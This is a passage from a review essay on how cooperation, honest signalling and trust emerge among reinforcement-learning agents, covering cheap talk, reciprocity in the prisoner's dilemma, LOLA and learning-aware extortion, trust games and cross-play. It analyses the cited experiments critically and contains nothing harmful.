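A more recent experiment also used random messages as a control. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) had two copies of the same LLM exchange lists of ten numbers, with no assigned meaning, before playing games such as the prisoner's dilemma. In one-shot games, the agents' choices varied with numbers that the agents had produced but not with random numbers presented in the same way, so the agents were responding to something in the messages. It is much less clear what the numbers meant, since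 many came from the payoff table and their effect on cooperation differed between models in both size and direction. Two copies of one model also share all their training, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether agents trained apart could understand each other.

### Learning from trusted peers

Agents might learn faster if they could teach one another. *Trust-Based Social Learning for Communication (TSLEC) Protocol Evolution in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Weinberg, 2025) describes four agents that negotiate over books, hats and other items. Agents that have done well send their best strategies to the rest. Each agent keeps a "trust" score for every peer, starting at 0.5. The score rises by 0.1 when the peer earns more than the agent's own recent average and falls by 0.05 otherwise. An agent adopts strategies only from peers that score above 0.7.

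With teaching, the agents needed 52.3 episodes on average to reach 90% of final performance, compared with 68.7 without it. Their final reward was only slightly higher (12.8 against 12.3). Trust scores correlated at 0.743 with how much learners improved.

This is weaker evidence about meaning than it might seem. A receiver decodes each message by looking it up in the sender's vocabulary, so no agent has to work out what another's symbols mean. Teaching mainly speeds up the spread of negotiating strategies.

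A peer's trust score tends to rise as long as the peer beats the learner's average more than a third of the time, which is the opposite of Weinberg's description of trust as slow to build and quick to erode. Copying a peer can still meet both conditions for trust-like behaviour, but the agents did not learn to trust selectively, because Weinberg wrote the trust rule into the program. The score also tracks a peer's earnings rather than its honesty.

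### When sender and receiver want different outcomes

Honesty becomes a problem once interests diverge. Game theorists call free signals between such agents cheap talk. Huttegger and colleagues give an example, with the sender's payoff first in each cell:

| | Receiver chooses High | Receiver chooses Low |
|---|---|---|
| **State is high (40%)** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **State is low (60%)** | 1, 0 | 0.8, 1 |

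The receiver earns more when its act matches the state. The sender always earns more when the receiver chooses High, much as a job applicant benefits from being hired whether or not she is qualified. If the sender signals honestly and the receiver believes it, the sender earns 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.88 on average and the receiver earns 1. But the sender can raise its payoff to 1 by always sending the "high" signal, which cuts the receiver's to 0.4. The receiver then does better by ignoring the signal and always choosing Low, which gives it 0.6 and the sender 0.48. Both earn less than under honest signalling, but neither can restore it alone.

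This can happen without a learning sender intending to deceive. In the low state, the "high" signal earns a reward of 1 and the honest signal earns 0.8, so reward favours the "high" signal as long as the receiver responds to it.

Honesty can become stable if sending the "high" signal reduces the sender's payoff by some amount c. Lying in the low state gains the sender 0.2 before this deduction, so lying leaves it worse off when c is above 0.2. In the high state, the signal is still worth sending if c is below 1. At c = 0.3, an honest sender averages 0.76, compared with 0.48 when the receiver ignores its signals.

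Free signals may also stay informative if agents rarely reach equilibrium. In Huttegger and colleagues' model of the same game, agents in a small population copy successful members and occasionally change at random. The population signals perfectly 57% of the time, although perfect signalling is not an equilibrium. A sender gains 0.40 by switching from ignored signals to honest ones, but only 0.12 by then switching to lying, so the first change spreads more easily. The effect weakens as the population grows.

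## How self-interested learners come to cooperate when interests conflict

Independent learners usually learn to defect in the prisoner's dilemma because defecting earns more whatever the other agent does. With the earlier payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0, an agent whose partner cooperates with probability q earns 3q on average by cooperating and 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q by defecting, which is 1 + q more. A Q-learner's estimate for defection therefore ends up higher, and a policy-gradient learner shifts towards defection at every step. Two agents that began by cooperating would each fall from 3 a round to 1, even though each step would have raised the reward of the agent that took it if the other had not changed its policy.

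### When reciprocity pays

Repeating the game helps only if the partner's later moves depend on the agent's earlier ones. Tit-for-tat, the best-known reciprocating policy, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. An agent that faces it has three plans worth considering, with these returns at discount factor γ:

| Plan against tit-for-tat | Return | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.6 | γ = 0.9 |
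|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3/(1 − γ) | 6 | 7.5 | 30 |
| Always defect | 5 + γ/(1 − γ) | 6 | 6.5 | 14 |
| Defect and cooperate in turn | 5/(1 − γ²) | 6.67 | 7.81 | 26.3 |

Cooperating beats constant defection when γ is above 1/2, but it beats alternating between defection and cooperation only when γ is above 2/3, so the threshold is 2/3. In general, γ must exceed both (T − R)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S), where R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting on a cooperator and S for cooperating with a defector. A chance that the game ends works like discounting, so if the game stops with probability 0.1 after each round, γ is in effect 0.9.

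Most of the prisoner's dilemma experiments below use payoffs with easier arithmetic, in which cooperating costs an agent 1 and gives its partner 2. (Some double these payoffs or subtract a constant, which leaves the incentives unchanged.) Suppose the partner cooperates with probability x after the agent cooperates and y after it defects. Cooperating now costs 1 and raises the partner's chance of cooperating next round by x − y, so it pays only if

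2γ(x − y) > 1.

For tit-for-tat, x − y is 1 and the threshold for γ is 1/2. At γ = 0.96, x − y must be above 0.52. But an untrained network responds similarly to cooperation and defection, so x − y starts near zero. Defecting therefore earns more reward at first, and both agents learn to defect before either learns to reciprocate. As in the climbing game, neither agent then has a reason to be the first to change.

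In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) trained policy-gradient learners under conditions that should have favoured cooperation. The learners remembered the previous round, began each game as if both had just cooperated, and played 20 rounds per game on average. They learned to cooperate reliably only when the researchers changed the payoffs so that cooperating was the better move even in a single round.

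### Dilemmas that take skill

In the prisoner's dilemma an agent cooperates by picking one of two actions. In most real situations it also has to learn how to cooperate or defect. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced games of this kind. A Markov game is a sequential social dilemma if it has cooperative and defecting policies whose long-run payoffs satisfy R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and either T > R (greed) or P > S (fear). The third condition rules out games like the rats' lever task, where taking turns to exploit each other gives a higher payoff than cooperating.

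In the game Gathering, two agents each get a reward of 1 for every apple they collect. Either can fire a beam at the other, and two hits remove the rival for a while. Hitting the rival brings no direct reward, but once the rival is removed, the remaining agent can collect apples alone. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one catches it, every wolf within a certain radius gets a reward, which is larger if both are there.

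Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of independent deep Q-learners, each with its own network. In the game Gathering, they varied how fast apples grew back and how long an agent stayed out after being hit. After 40 million training steps, agents fired at each other more often where apples were scarce or where a hit removed the rival for longer. In a second game, Wolfpack, a larger group bonus or capture radius led to more joint captures. Some wolves met up first and hunted together, while others found the prey and waited for a partner.

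Larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to the extra capacity helping agents learn the harder behaviour in each game. In Gathering, an agent can collect apples almost without regard to its rival, but it has to track a moving rival to hit it. In Wolfpack, hunting together is harder than hunting alone because it takes coordination. A payoff table would not have shown this difference, because both games can reduce to a prisoner's dilemma when researchers pair trained cooperators and defectors and tabulate their scores.

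In both games, agents that discounted the future less defected more. They chose actions from their current view alone and had no memory of how a partner had behaved, so a longer horizon could not support reciprocity. The result therefore doesn't contradict the reciprocity condition. In Gathering, a longer horizon probably just made tagging more attractive, since the benefit of tagging comes later. The reward did not include concern for the partner, and nothing in the results suggests that the agents learned any, since they left each other alone when tagging didn't increase their own reward.

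### Building a reciprocator from learned policies

Lerer and Peysakhovich got around the problem by training the two halves of tit-for-tat separately and writing the rule that connects them by hand. Their agent, amTFT, works as follows:

1. In self-play, one pair of networks learns with each agent rewarded for its own score, which produces a defecting policy. Another pair learns with each agent rewarded for the sum of both scores, which produces a cooperative policy.
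2. In a new game, amTFT starts with the cooperative policy. Whenever the partner departs from that policy, amTFT simulates the game with and without the departure to estimate how much the partner gained.
3. It adds up these gains. When the total passes a threshold, it switches to the defecting policy for just long enough that the partner loses more than it gained.
4. It then goes back to cooperating.

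Under some assumptions about the punishment phase, a partner does best to cooperate with amTFT if its value from mutual cooperation always exceeds its value from mutual defection by at least d/γ, where d is the most it could gain from one departure from cooperation. In the dilemma with payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0, this means 2/(1 − γ) > 2/γ, or γ > 1/2. The threshold is lower than tit-for-tat's 2/3 because amTFT can punish for more than one round.

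The researchers tested amTFT in a game called Coins. Two agents move around a 5 × 5 grid and earn 1 for any coin they pick up, but taking a coin of the other's colour costs the other 2. Each cell shows the average score of the agent on the left:

| | Against a cooperator | Against a defector | Against amTFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperator** | 68 | −56 | 65 |
| **Defector** | 109 | 2 | 32 |
| **amTFT** | 69 | −14 | 63 |

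Two amTFT agents did almost as well as two unconditional cooperators, and a partner earned about twice as much by cooperating with amTFT as by defecting. A stricter agent, which defected permanently after any departure from its own cooperative policy, scored only 2 with a copy of itself because it treated harmless differences in movement as defections. amTFT responds only to departures that benefit the partner. A new, selfish learner learned to cooperate when it trained against a fixed amTFT agent, but learned to take every coin when it trained against a fixed unconditional cooperator.

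In this design, only the cooperative policy's reward includes concern for the partner. The programmers wrote the switching rule, so the reciprocity is neither learned nor a result of that concern.

### Learning that anticipates the partner's learning

Reciprocity can also emerge from the learning rule itself, if that rule takes into account that the partner is learning too. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed a method of this kind, known as LOLA. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two agents' policies and V₁ and V₂ their expected returns. A "naive" learner takes an ordinary policy-gradient step of size δ:

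θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁

Here ∇₁ means the slope with respect to θ₁. A LOLA agent instead maximises the return it would get after the partner has taken one naive step of size η. This adds a term:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

The new term is the product of two quantities. The first is how much a change in the partner's policy would affect the agent's return. The second is how much the agent's own policy affects the direction in which the partner learns.

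A small example shows why this favours reciprocity. Let the agent cooperate with probability x after the partner cooperates and y after it defects, and let the partner cooperate with probability q regardless. With a cost of 1, a benefit of 2 and no discounting, the average rewards per round are

- agent: 2q − [qx + (1 − q)y]
- partner: 2[qx + (1 − q)y] − q

The partner's slope with respect to q is 2(x − y) − 1, so it learns to cooperate only if x − y is above 1/2. If x, y and q all start at 0.5, the naive update lowers x and y by 0.5δ each, and the agent moves towards unconditional defection. LOLA's extra term adds 4ηδ to the change in x and subtracts the same amount from the change in y. At η = 0.25, x rises by 0.5δ and y falls by 1.5δ. The agent moves towards tit-for-tat because a reciprocating policy would steer the partner towards cooperating, which benefits the agent.

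Foerster and colleagues ran 50 pairs of naive learners and 50 pairs of LOLA agents, with a discount factor of γ = 0.96, in a version of the game where mutual cooperation pays −1 and mutual defection −2. Naive learners averaged −1.98 and LOLA agents −1.06. The LOLA agents' choices matched tit-for-tat 81.0% of the time, compared with 20.8% for the naive learners. In a separate comparison, a LOLA agent paired with a naive learner earned −1.28 and its partner −1.54, both better than two naive learners did together. In Coins, about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour, while naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour.

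Each LOLA agent uses the other's parameters to calculate its update, so LOLA agents are not independent learners. When they had to estimate those parameters from the partner's behaviour, the share of coins they collected that were their own colour fell to about 60%. The method also assumes that the partner is naive, which is false when both use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls the result "arrogant" behaviour, in which each agent tries to steer the other without adapting to being steered. This may be why LOLA can push agents away from stable outcomes, a problem that *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) addressed with a modified update.

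### From extortion to cooperation

LOLA optimises only its own reward, and later work suggests that its cooperation arises from attempts to exploit the partner. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, trained agents to influence a learning partner without access to the partner's parameters. A naive partner updated its policy after each batch of 16 parallel ten-round games. The learning-aware agent, whose network could remember earlier games, updated its own policy only after 20 such batches, so its later rewards reflected any effect its moves had on what the partner learned.

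Against naive learners, these agents learned extortion, making cooperation the partner's best response while keeping most of the benefit for themselves. Suppose an extorter cooperates with probability 0.6 after the partner cooperates and never after the partner defects. Since 0.6 is above 1/2, a patient partner does best to cooperate every time. The partner then earns 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2 a round, and the extorter earns 2 − 0.6 = 1.4.

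When two extorters meet, each faces a partner that rewards cooperation, so each gains by cooperating more. Meulemans and colleagues found that extortion policies turned into cooperative ones when learning-aware agents trained against each other. But agents that trained only against each other from the start kept defecting. They needed naive learners among their training partners (75% in the main experiment), because an agent gains from trying to influence a partner only if that partner visibly learns.

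The same analysis explains LOLA's success and predicts when it fails. When a LOLA agent looks one or a few steps ahead, the partner it models is still much like the real one, which is also an extorter. If it looks many steps ahead, however, the modelled partner becomes a naive learner that is easy to influence. In simulations with 20 steps of look-ahead, the agents tried to extort each other and both earned little.

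Cooperation also depended on how heavily the algorithm weighted the reward from the current game. One game in a batch of 16 has only a small influence on the partner's update, and an algorithm that gives the current reward too much weight fails to account for it. Groups trained with an earlier method that had this flaw ended up defecting. The corrected method also worked in CleanUp-lite, a grid world where apples grow only if someone cleans a river and agents can freeze each other with a beam. Learning-aware agents shared the cleaning more evenly and fired the beam less often than agents trained by other methods.

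### Uncertainty about whether the partner is a friend

*Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (Baker, 2020) changes agents' rewards only during training, whereas some other methods permanently reward agents for a partner's success or for something modelled on guilt or empathy. During training, agents share rewards in randomly chosen proportions that change from episode to episode, and in some episodes they share nothing. Each agent sees only a noisy reading of the proportions, with its own level of noise.

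In Baker's prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 2 and raises its partner's by 4. An agent that puts weight w on its own payoff and 1 − w on its partner's does better to cooperate, even in a single round, if 4(1 − w) > 2w, or w < 2/3. Many training partners therefore have a reason to cooperate, but many others do not. Since readings of these weights are unreliable, an agent learns more about its partner from the partner's actions.

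Baker then tested the agents in the original game, with no sharing and no noise. They cooperated with copies of themselves, and they defected more against a policy that always defects than against one that always cooperates. Removing parts of the method changed the outcome:

| Training condition | Behaviour in the original game |
|---|---|
| No reward sharing | Mutual defection |
| Random sharing, each agent with its own noise and noise level | Cooperation and reciprocity |
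| Random sharing, own noise but a common noise level | Cooperation with weaker reciprocity, often even towards a constant defector |
| Random sharing, identical readings for both agents | Mutual defection, no reciprocity |
| Nearly equal sharing, no noise | No reciprocity |

Reciprocity depended on the agents knowing different things, because sharing alone gives them a reason to cooperate but little reason to watch each other. It was also much more stable when each agent had a 10% chance in training of being replaced by an earlier version of itself, which made partners more varied. In two grid-world dilemmas, however, the noise made no difference, and random sharing was enough for cooperation.

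The training reward thus included concern for the partner, which was absent from the test. The agents may have learned to value a partner's payoff in general, or they may have learned only to match its behaviour, which would be enough to explain the results. Their cooperation could also harm outsiders. In a survival game with food for only two of three agents, one agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in an episode, which suggests that the other two had formed a coalition against it.

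Baker's agents could learn about a partner, though imperfectly, by watching it play others. Public reputations make this easier. Chiva Gil (2026), in *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained 500 selfish Q-learners that met at random for single rounds and saw each other's reputation. A fixed norm labelled each agent good or bad. Under "stern judging", an agent is labelled good if it cooperates with a good agent or defects against a bad one. Under this norm and one other, the population came to cooperate once enough agents were choosing by reputation. Under the remaining norms, it ended up defecting. The results also depended on the learning algorithm. The agents' rewards included no concern for others, but the designer wrote the norm that made a good reputation valuable.

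### Working out the partner during play

Selfish independent learners can cooperate without shared rewards, public reputations or a special learning rule. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, achieved this mainly by varying the agents' partners. Agents played half of their 100-round games against another learning agent and half against simple fixed policies, whose randomly chosen action probabilities depended only on the previous round. The agents were not told which kind of partner they faced. Each agent's network processed the whole history of the game, so it could adapt within a game without changing its parameters, which is called in-context learning.

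The researchers then reproduced the process in stages:

1. An agent trained only against the fixed policies learned to identify its partner from the first rounds and to switch to the best reply.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The newcomer learned extortion, because a partner that adapts within a game is one that it can steer. It averaged about 0.9 or 1.25 a round, depending on the algorithm, where mutual cooperation pays 1.
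3. They trained two extorters against each other. Each drew the other into cooperating more within a game, and training then reinforced the change.

In the mixed pool, each agent both adapts quickly within a game, as the naive learners did in Meulemans and colleagues' experiments, and learns slowly across games how to exploit partners that adapt. The agents' cooperation meets both conditions for trust-like behaviour, because it benefits them only if the partner responds, and they mostly defected against fixed policies that did not reciprocate. No agent was rewarded for its partner's gains, and the agents came to cooperate through learning to exploit their partners.

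Removing the fixed policies, or telling each agent at the start what kind of partner it had, turned cooperation into mutual defection. Without the fixed policies, agents had no need to work out whom they were facing. Agents that knew their partner's type could choose the right reply to each fixed policy without learning to adapt, and extortion doesn't work on a partner that doesn't adapt. Even with the right training, cooperation was not always stable. With a standard actor-critic algorithm, pairs of former extorters began to cooperate in the third stage, but some later went back to defecting, depending on the random seed.

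## How agents learn to rely on a partner in trust games

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player both takes a risk on the other and has a chance to exploit the other. The trust game gives these two roles to different players, so experimenters can measure reliance on a partner separately from reliability. *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995) introduced the game as an experiment with people. Two strangers each received $10. One, the trustor, could send any part of it to the other, the trustee, and the experimenters tripled the amount sent. The trustee could then return as much as he liked. The design excluded contracts, threats of punishment and repeated play.

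If both players care only about their own money, the trustee should keep everything he receives, because returning any would leave him with less and he will not play with the trustor again. The trustor can foresee this, so she should send nothing. Both then stay at $10, although they would have had $40 to share if she had sent the full amount.

EconPort's *Investment Game*, a page in an online handbook of experimental economics, reports that 55 of 60 trustors sent money. Their average return was a loss of $0.50, or a gain of $1.10 when players had first seen how earlier pairs behaved. *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf et al., 2006) cites a survey of such experiments in which the return to trust was about zero. Some people may send money out of generosity, but the transfer alone doesn't show whether they did. Agents that learn only from their own payoffs have no such motive,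 so they need another reason to invest.

### When relying on a partner pays

A version with two choices for each player shows what that reason could be:

| | Trustor's payoff | Trustee's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Trustor withholds | 0 | 0 |
| Trustor invests, trustee honours the trust | 2 | 2 |
| Trustor invests, trustee abuses the trust | −2 | 3 |

If the trustor expects the trustee to honour its trust with probability p, investing earns it 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2 on average, so it should invest if p is above 1/2. In a single round, though, a selfish trustee always betrays that trust, because doing so earns it 3 instead of 2.

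In a repeated trust game, a trustee that abuses trust can lose future investment. If the trustor never invests again after an abuse, a trustee with discount factor γ earns 2/(1 − γ) by always honouring trust and 3 by abusing it once. It should therefore honour trust if γ is above 1/3, which is the same kind of condition as for reciprocity in the prisoner's dilemma. If the trustor withholds for only one round after each abuse, the trustee earns 2 + 2γ over the two rounds by honouring trust and 3 by abusing it, so the threshold rises to 1/2. The trustor does not need to want to punish the trustee, because withholding is its best choice once it expects further abuse.

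A trustor that has to learn p from experience has another problem, because it gets no evidence about the trustee while it withholds. For example, a Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.2 might start with estimates of 0 for both actions. If the trustee abuses its first investment, its estimate for investing falls to −0.4 and it stops investing, even if the trustee would have honoured nine investments out of ten. One honoured investment would raise the estimate to 0.08 and lead the agent to invest again, but if it picks a random action in 10% of rounds, it will invest only about once every 20 rounds until then.

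### Learning about a partner that doesn't learn

The simplest experiments give the trustor a partner with a fixed strategy. *AI Agents Learn to Trust* reports that agents learn how much to trust by playing the game, and concludes that "trust can arise from pure self interest". In *Towards Machines that Trust*, Nobandegani, Rish and Shultz (2023) support this claim with mathematical analysis and simulations. With probability p, their trustee program returns a fraction a of what it receives, and otherwise it returns nothing. If the experimenters multiply transfers by K, each unit sent brings back apK units on average. The trustor should send everything if apK is above 1 and nothing if it is below 1.

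The trustor could send any of eleven amounts, from nothing to its whole endowment. It learned by Thompson sampling, a method that avoids giving up on an option too early. For each amount, the trustor counted how often the trustee had returned something and how often nothing. It then drew a random guess at the probability of a return, from a distribution that narrowed as evidence accumulated, and sent the amount that looked best under its current guesses. In simulations of ten trustors over 20,000 trials, with K = 3 and p = 0.5, the trustors learned to send nothing when the trustee returned half of what it received (apK = 0.75) and everything when it returned everything (apK = 1.5).

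This meets both conditions for trust-like behaviour, since the trustor gains from the transfer only if the trustee returns it, and the trustor adjusts to the trustee's record. However, the trustor would have learned the same way from a slot machine with the same odds, because the trustee had no interests of its own and did not respond to how the trustor treated it. The trustor's program also included the size of any return, so the trustor had to learn only how often returns came.

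The experiment therefore supports the claim that a self-interested learner will learn to rely on a reliable partner. It doesn't explain why a partner would be reliable, and no selfish trustee would give back everything it received. *AI Agents Learn to Trust* also describes the work as a step towards agents whose values align with human values, but these trustors value only their own payoff.

### When both partners learn

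Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Decoding trust*, let both sides learn from reward. Two Q-learners took turns as trustor and trustee, and each kept a separate table of estimates for each role. The trustor could keep its endowment of 1, which left the trustee with nothing, or send all of it. The trustee then received 3 and could either return half, so that each player earned 1.5, or keep everything. With these payoffs, a trustor should invest only if it thinks the trustee is more than 2/3 likely to reciprocate.

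In the main example the learning rate was 0.1, the discount factor 0.9 and the exploration rate 0.01. (The learning and exploration rates started higher, which sped up the process without changing the outcome.) Trust developed in three stages:

1. Trustees at first reciprocate no more than about half the time, so investing loses money on average. Trustees also earn more from an investment by keeping all of it. The agents learn to withhold as trustors and to betray as trustees.
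2. After roughly 100 rounds, trustees receive few investments and betrayal loses its advantage. They begin to favour reciprocating, and after a delay trustors begin to invest.
3. Investment now makes reciprocity more rewarding, and reciprocity makes investment more rewarding. In the end the trustee prefers to reciprocate whatever happened in the previous round. The trustor invests if the trustee last reciprocated and withholds if it last betrayed.

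The trustor learned its final rule through play, and the rule makes investment depend on the partner's record, as trust-like behaviour requires. Agents that both trusted and reciprocated made up more than 60% of the total when the learning rate was low and the discount factor high. At a learning rate of 0.9, each new result erased most of what an agent had learned before, and trust failed to develop. It also failed at a discount factor of 0.1, where future investments counted for too little to outweigh the gain from betrayal. Trust declined steadily as a higher exploration rate made agents' moves more random. Trust developed in a chain of 50 agents as well as in isolated pairs. Each agent in the chain played with two neighbours, and the share that trusted and reciprocated settled at about 70%.

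Zheng and colleagues also varied the multiplier and the share ω that a reciprocating trustee returns. Trust developed only if the investor at least broke even when the trustee reciprocated, which requires ω to be at least 1/3 when the investment is tripled. Trust disappeared when ω exceeded about 0.8, and reached its highest levels only when ω was below about 0.5. These two upper limits hardly depended on the multiplier. The researchers infer that individuals "desire a fair division of the pie".

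The agents' tables contain only estimates of their own future payoffs, though, and self-interest would produce much the same pattern. If we ignore the change of roles and write G for the investment after multiplication, a trustee earns (1 − ω)G each round by reciprocating, or G once by betraying. If betrayal ends investment for good, reciprocating is the better choice when ω is below γ, which is 0.9 here. If the trustor withholds investment for only one round, reciprocating is better when (1 − ω)(1 + γ) is above 1, or ω is below about 0.47. The observed limits of 0.5 and 0.8 lie between these two values. G cancels out of both calculations, which would explain why the multiplier made so little difference.

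Neural networks can learn to trust in a similar way. In *Building Socially Intelligent AI Systems*, published in *Management Science*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained deep Q-networks to play the trust game with one another, without any data on human behaviour. Under certain conditions, the agents' decisions were qualitatively similar to people's. *Building socially intelligent AI*, an article in UNSW BusinessThink, which is published by one researcher's university, reports further results. The agents learned in fixed pairs, and how much they cooperated depended nonlinearly on the length of their memory and the weight they gave to future rewards. The researchers call these findings "eerily similar" to what is known about trust in humans.

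The similarity between the agents' behaviour and human trust is real but easy to overstate. Agents with fixed partners can base each investment on what the partner returned before, whereas Berg and colleagues excluded repeated play so that it could not explain their results. Their participants sent money without the incentive that makes trust worthwhile for learning agents, so similar decisions can have different causes. INFORMS, which publishes the journal, went further than the researchers in its press release *Can Artificial Intelligence Agents Develop Trust With Humans*, answering yes in the headline even though the agents had trained only with one another.

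Repeated games offer a fairer comparison with people. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which experienced players trusted much less when the number of rounds was fixed than when it was open-ended. An agent that learns from future rewards should show the same difference. But the review warns that other models of learning may reproduce the same behaviour, and that the theory needs more direct tests on people.

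### Trust scores that designers supply

Zheng and colleagues use "trust" to describe what the agents in their experiment do, and their program has no variable called trust. Other designers give each agent an explicit trust score, as Weinberg did for agents that teach one another. How much these agents learn about trusting depends on whether the score only informs their choices or determines them.

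Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Payoffs and perception mediate environmental feedback in an N-player trust game*, used scores only as information for investors. In every round, their program randomly matched 240 investors with 120 trustees. Each investor kept a score between 0 and 1 for every trustee, starting at 0.5. After each investment, the program multiplied the score by 0.95, then added 0.05 if the trustee had honoured the trust. The investor's policy used only three levels of the score, with boundaries at 1/3 and 2/3, so a trustee had to honour eight investments in a row from the same investor to move from 0.5 to the top level. A given pair met about once in 120 rounds, so this would take nearly 1,000 rounds. Investors learned through Q-learning whether to invest more at higher levels.

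The investors also differed in how heavily they weighted losses. With a multiplier of 4, an honoured investment gained 1 and an abused one lost 1. An investor that counts losses at λ times their size should then invest if p is above λ/(1 + λ):

| Investor type | λ | Invest if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-seeking | 0.5 | 1/3 |
| Risk-neutral | 1 | 1/2 |
| Risk-averse | 2 | 2/3 |

These thresholds fit the results, since successful trust became more common as the multiplier rose and risk-seeking investors led the increase. The trustees' behaviour is harder to interpret because their reward included a bonus for improving their reputation, so the game's payoffs alone did not make them trustworthy.

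Trust was also less stable than in Zheng and colleagues' pairs, although the investors had the same learning rate of 0.1 and discount factor of 0.9. At high multipliers, successful trust declined as the agents kept learning, even with fixed payoffs. When Guo and colleagues extended their runs from 12,000 to 36,000 rounds, trust kept declining under two sets of conditions and recovered late under a third. Slow updating and a long horizon evidently don't guarantee lasting trust in a large population. Random matching may partly explain this, since a trustee that abuses one investor will usually meet others in the next round.

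### Emergent Trust Learning

Chen, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *In Trust We Survive*, give a trust score much more influence. Their algorithm, Emergent Trust Learning (ETL), is a set of rules that designers can add to an existing learning agent. Each agent has a trust value T between −1 and 1, which the program updates after every step:

T ← T + a·s − b·d + c·(T̄ − T)

Any result below −1 or above 1 is set to the nearer limit. The "support" signal s, between 0 and 1, measures how favourable the outcome was for the agent. The "dissatisfaction" signal d measures harm, risk or unfairness. T̄ is a long-run average of T, and a, b and c are constants. If T is 0.4, T̄ is 0.3 and all three constants are 0.1, a good outcome (s = 0.8, d = 0) raises T to 0.47, and a bad one (s = 0, d = 0.5) lowers it to 0.34.

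The agent records the trust value T with each situation, so it can learn which actions worked at which level of trust. It keeps a short-term record of recent steps and a long-term record of all steps. Trust also controls the exploration rate ε. If T has fluctuated a lot, ε rises by 10% per step, up to a maximum of 0.9. Otherwise it falls by 0.5% per step. At these rates, ε can double in about seven steps but takes nearly 140 to halve. Trust also affects which action the agent chooses. If T is above 0.5 and a separate score rates the situation as stable, the agent uses what it has learned with probability 1 − ε. If either condition fails, it does so with probability ε and otherwise experiments.

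None of these rules requires the agent to know who its partner is. Chen and colleagues present this as an advantage, because the method works among anonymous players. It also means that T may reflect how well things have gone for the agent rather than how any partner has behaved.

One of the three environments used to test ETL was a grid world where agents harvested resources from tiles that needed time to recover. Over 30 runs, ETL agents clashed less often than agents with the same underlying learner but no trust mechanism, and they left more resources unused at the end. This comparison is the best evidence that the trust mechanism changes behaviour, but agents that merely learned to avoid exhausted tiles would produce similar results.

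In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, ETL agents played 500-round games against fixed strategies, including tit-for-tat, constant defection and random play. Two other opponents changed their behaviour partway through to test whether they could exploit or regain the agents' trust. Mutual cooperation yields 3 per round, and ETL had the largest share of games with an average payoff above 2.5. Chen and colleagues report that it cooperated stably with reciprocating opponents and withdrew from defectors. The ranking alone doesn't show that cooperation was responsible, because against random play constant defection averages 3 and passes the threshold, while tit-for-tat averages 2.25 and misses it.

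The remaining environment, the Tower, has four floors with one agent on each. A platform carrying four units of food moves down from the top, and each agent can take up to two units. An agent's reward is the amount it eats, or −1 if it starves. After every round, the program shuffles the agents among the floors. ETL kept its success rate above 90%, while Q-learning and another standard method failed to cooperate stably. When the researchers forced all agents to be greedy for the first 200 episodes, ETL's success rate still passed 90% after about 3,000 episodes.

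An earlier version of the algorithm shows more clearly where this moderation can come from. Chen (2025), in *In Trust We Survive*, a master's thesis with the same main title as the later paper but a different subtitle, used the share of the original food still on the platform as the support signal. That signal depends heavily on the agent's floor:

| Agent's floor | Signal if every agent above took one unit | Signal if every agent above took as much as it could |
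|---|---|---|
| Second from top | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Third from top | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0.25 | 0 |

The agent second from the top thus gets a stronger "support" signal when the agent above it is greedy (0.5) than the bottom-floor agent gets when all three agents above it show restraint (0.25). Greed lowers the signal on any given floor, so T contains some information about the others' behaviour, but T also depends on the random shuffle.

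In the thesis, trust also affects how much the agent takes. If T is above 0.5 and the agent isn't very hungry, the program makes it take one unit. If T is below −0.3 or the agent is very hungry, the program makes it take two. Otherwise, the agent chooses for itself. Chen defines the success rate as the share of agents that choose to take no more than one unit, which is what the program makes trusting agents do unless they are very hungry. The results are consistent with this rule producing the success. The success rate was close to 90% almost from the start. In a separate test, it was over 90% when trust could change faster (a = 0.1) and about 75% when trust changed more slowly (a = 0.01).

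The reward in ETL contains no bonus for cooperating, so Chen and colleagues argue that cooperation must emerge because it helps agents avoid unstable or punishing conditions. But at least in the thesis version, the designer had already decided that a trusting agent should show restraint, so what emerged was mainly the level of T. An agent with no trust value that always took one unit would have a success rate of 100%.

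## What happens when agents trained apart are first paired

Most of the experiments so far tested agents with the partners they had trained with. Their success shows that learners can adapt to each other, but not that either would do as well with a new partner. Cross-play tests this by pairing agents from separate training runs.

### Self-play and cross-play scores

Suppose a researcher runs the same training program S times and gets S pairs of agents. Let M(i, j) be the average return when the first player comes from run i and the second from run j. The two scores are then

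SP = (1/S) × the sum of M(i, i) over all runs

XP = 1/(S(S − 1)) × the sum of M(i, j) over all i ≠ j

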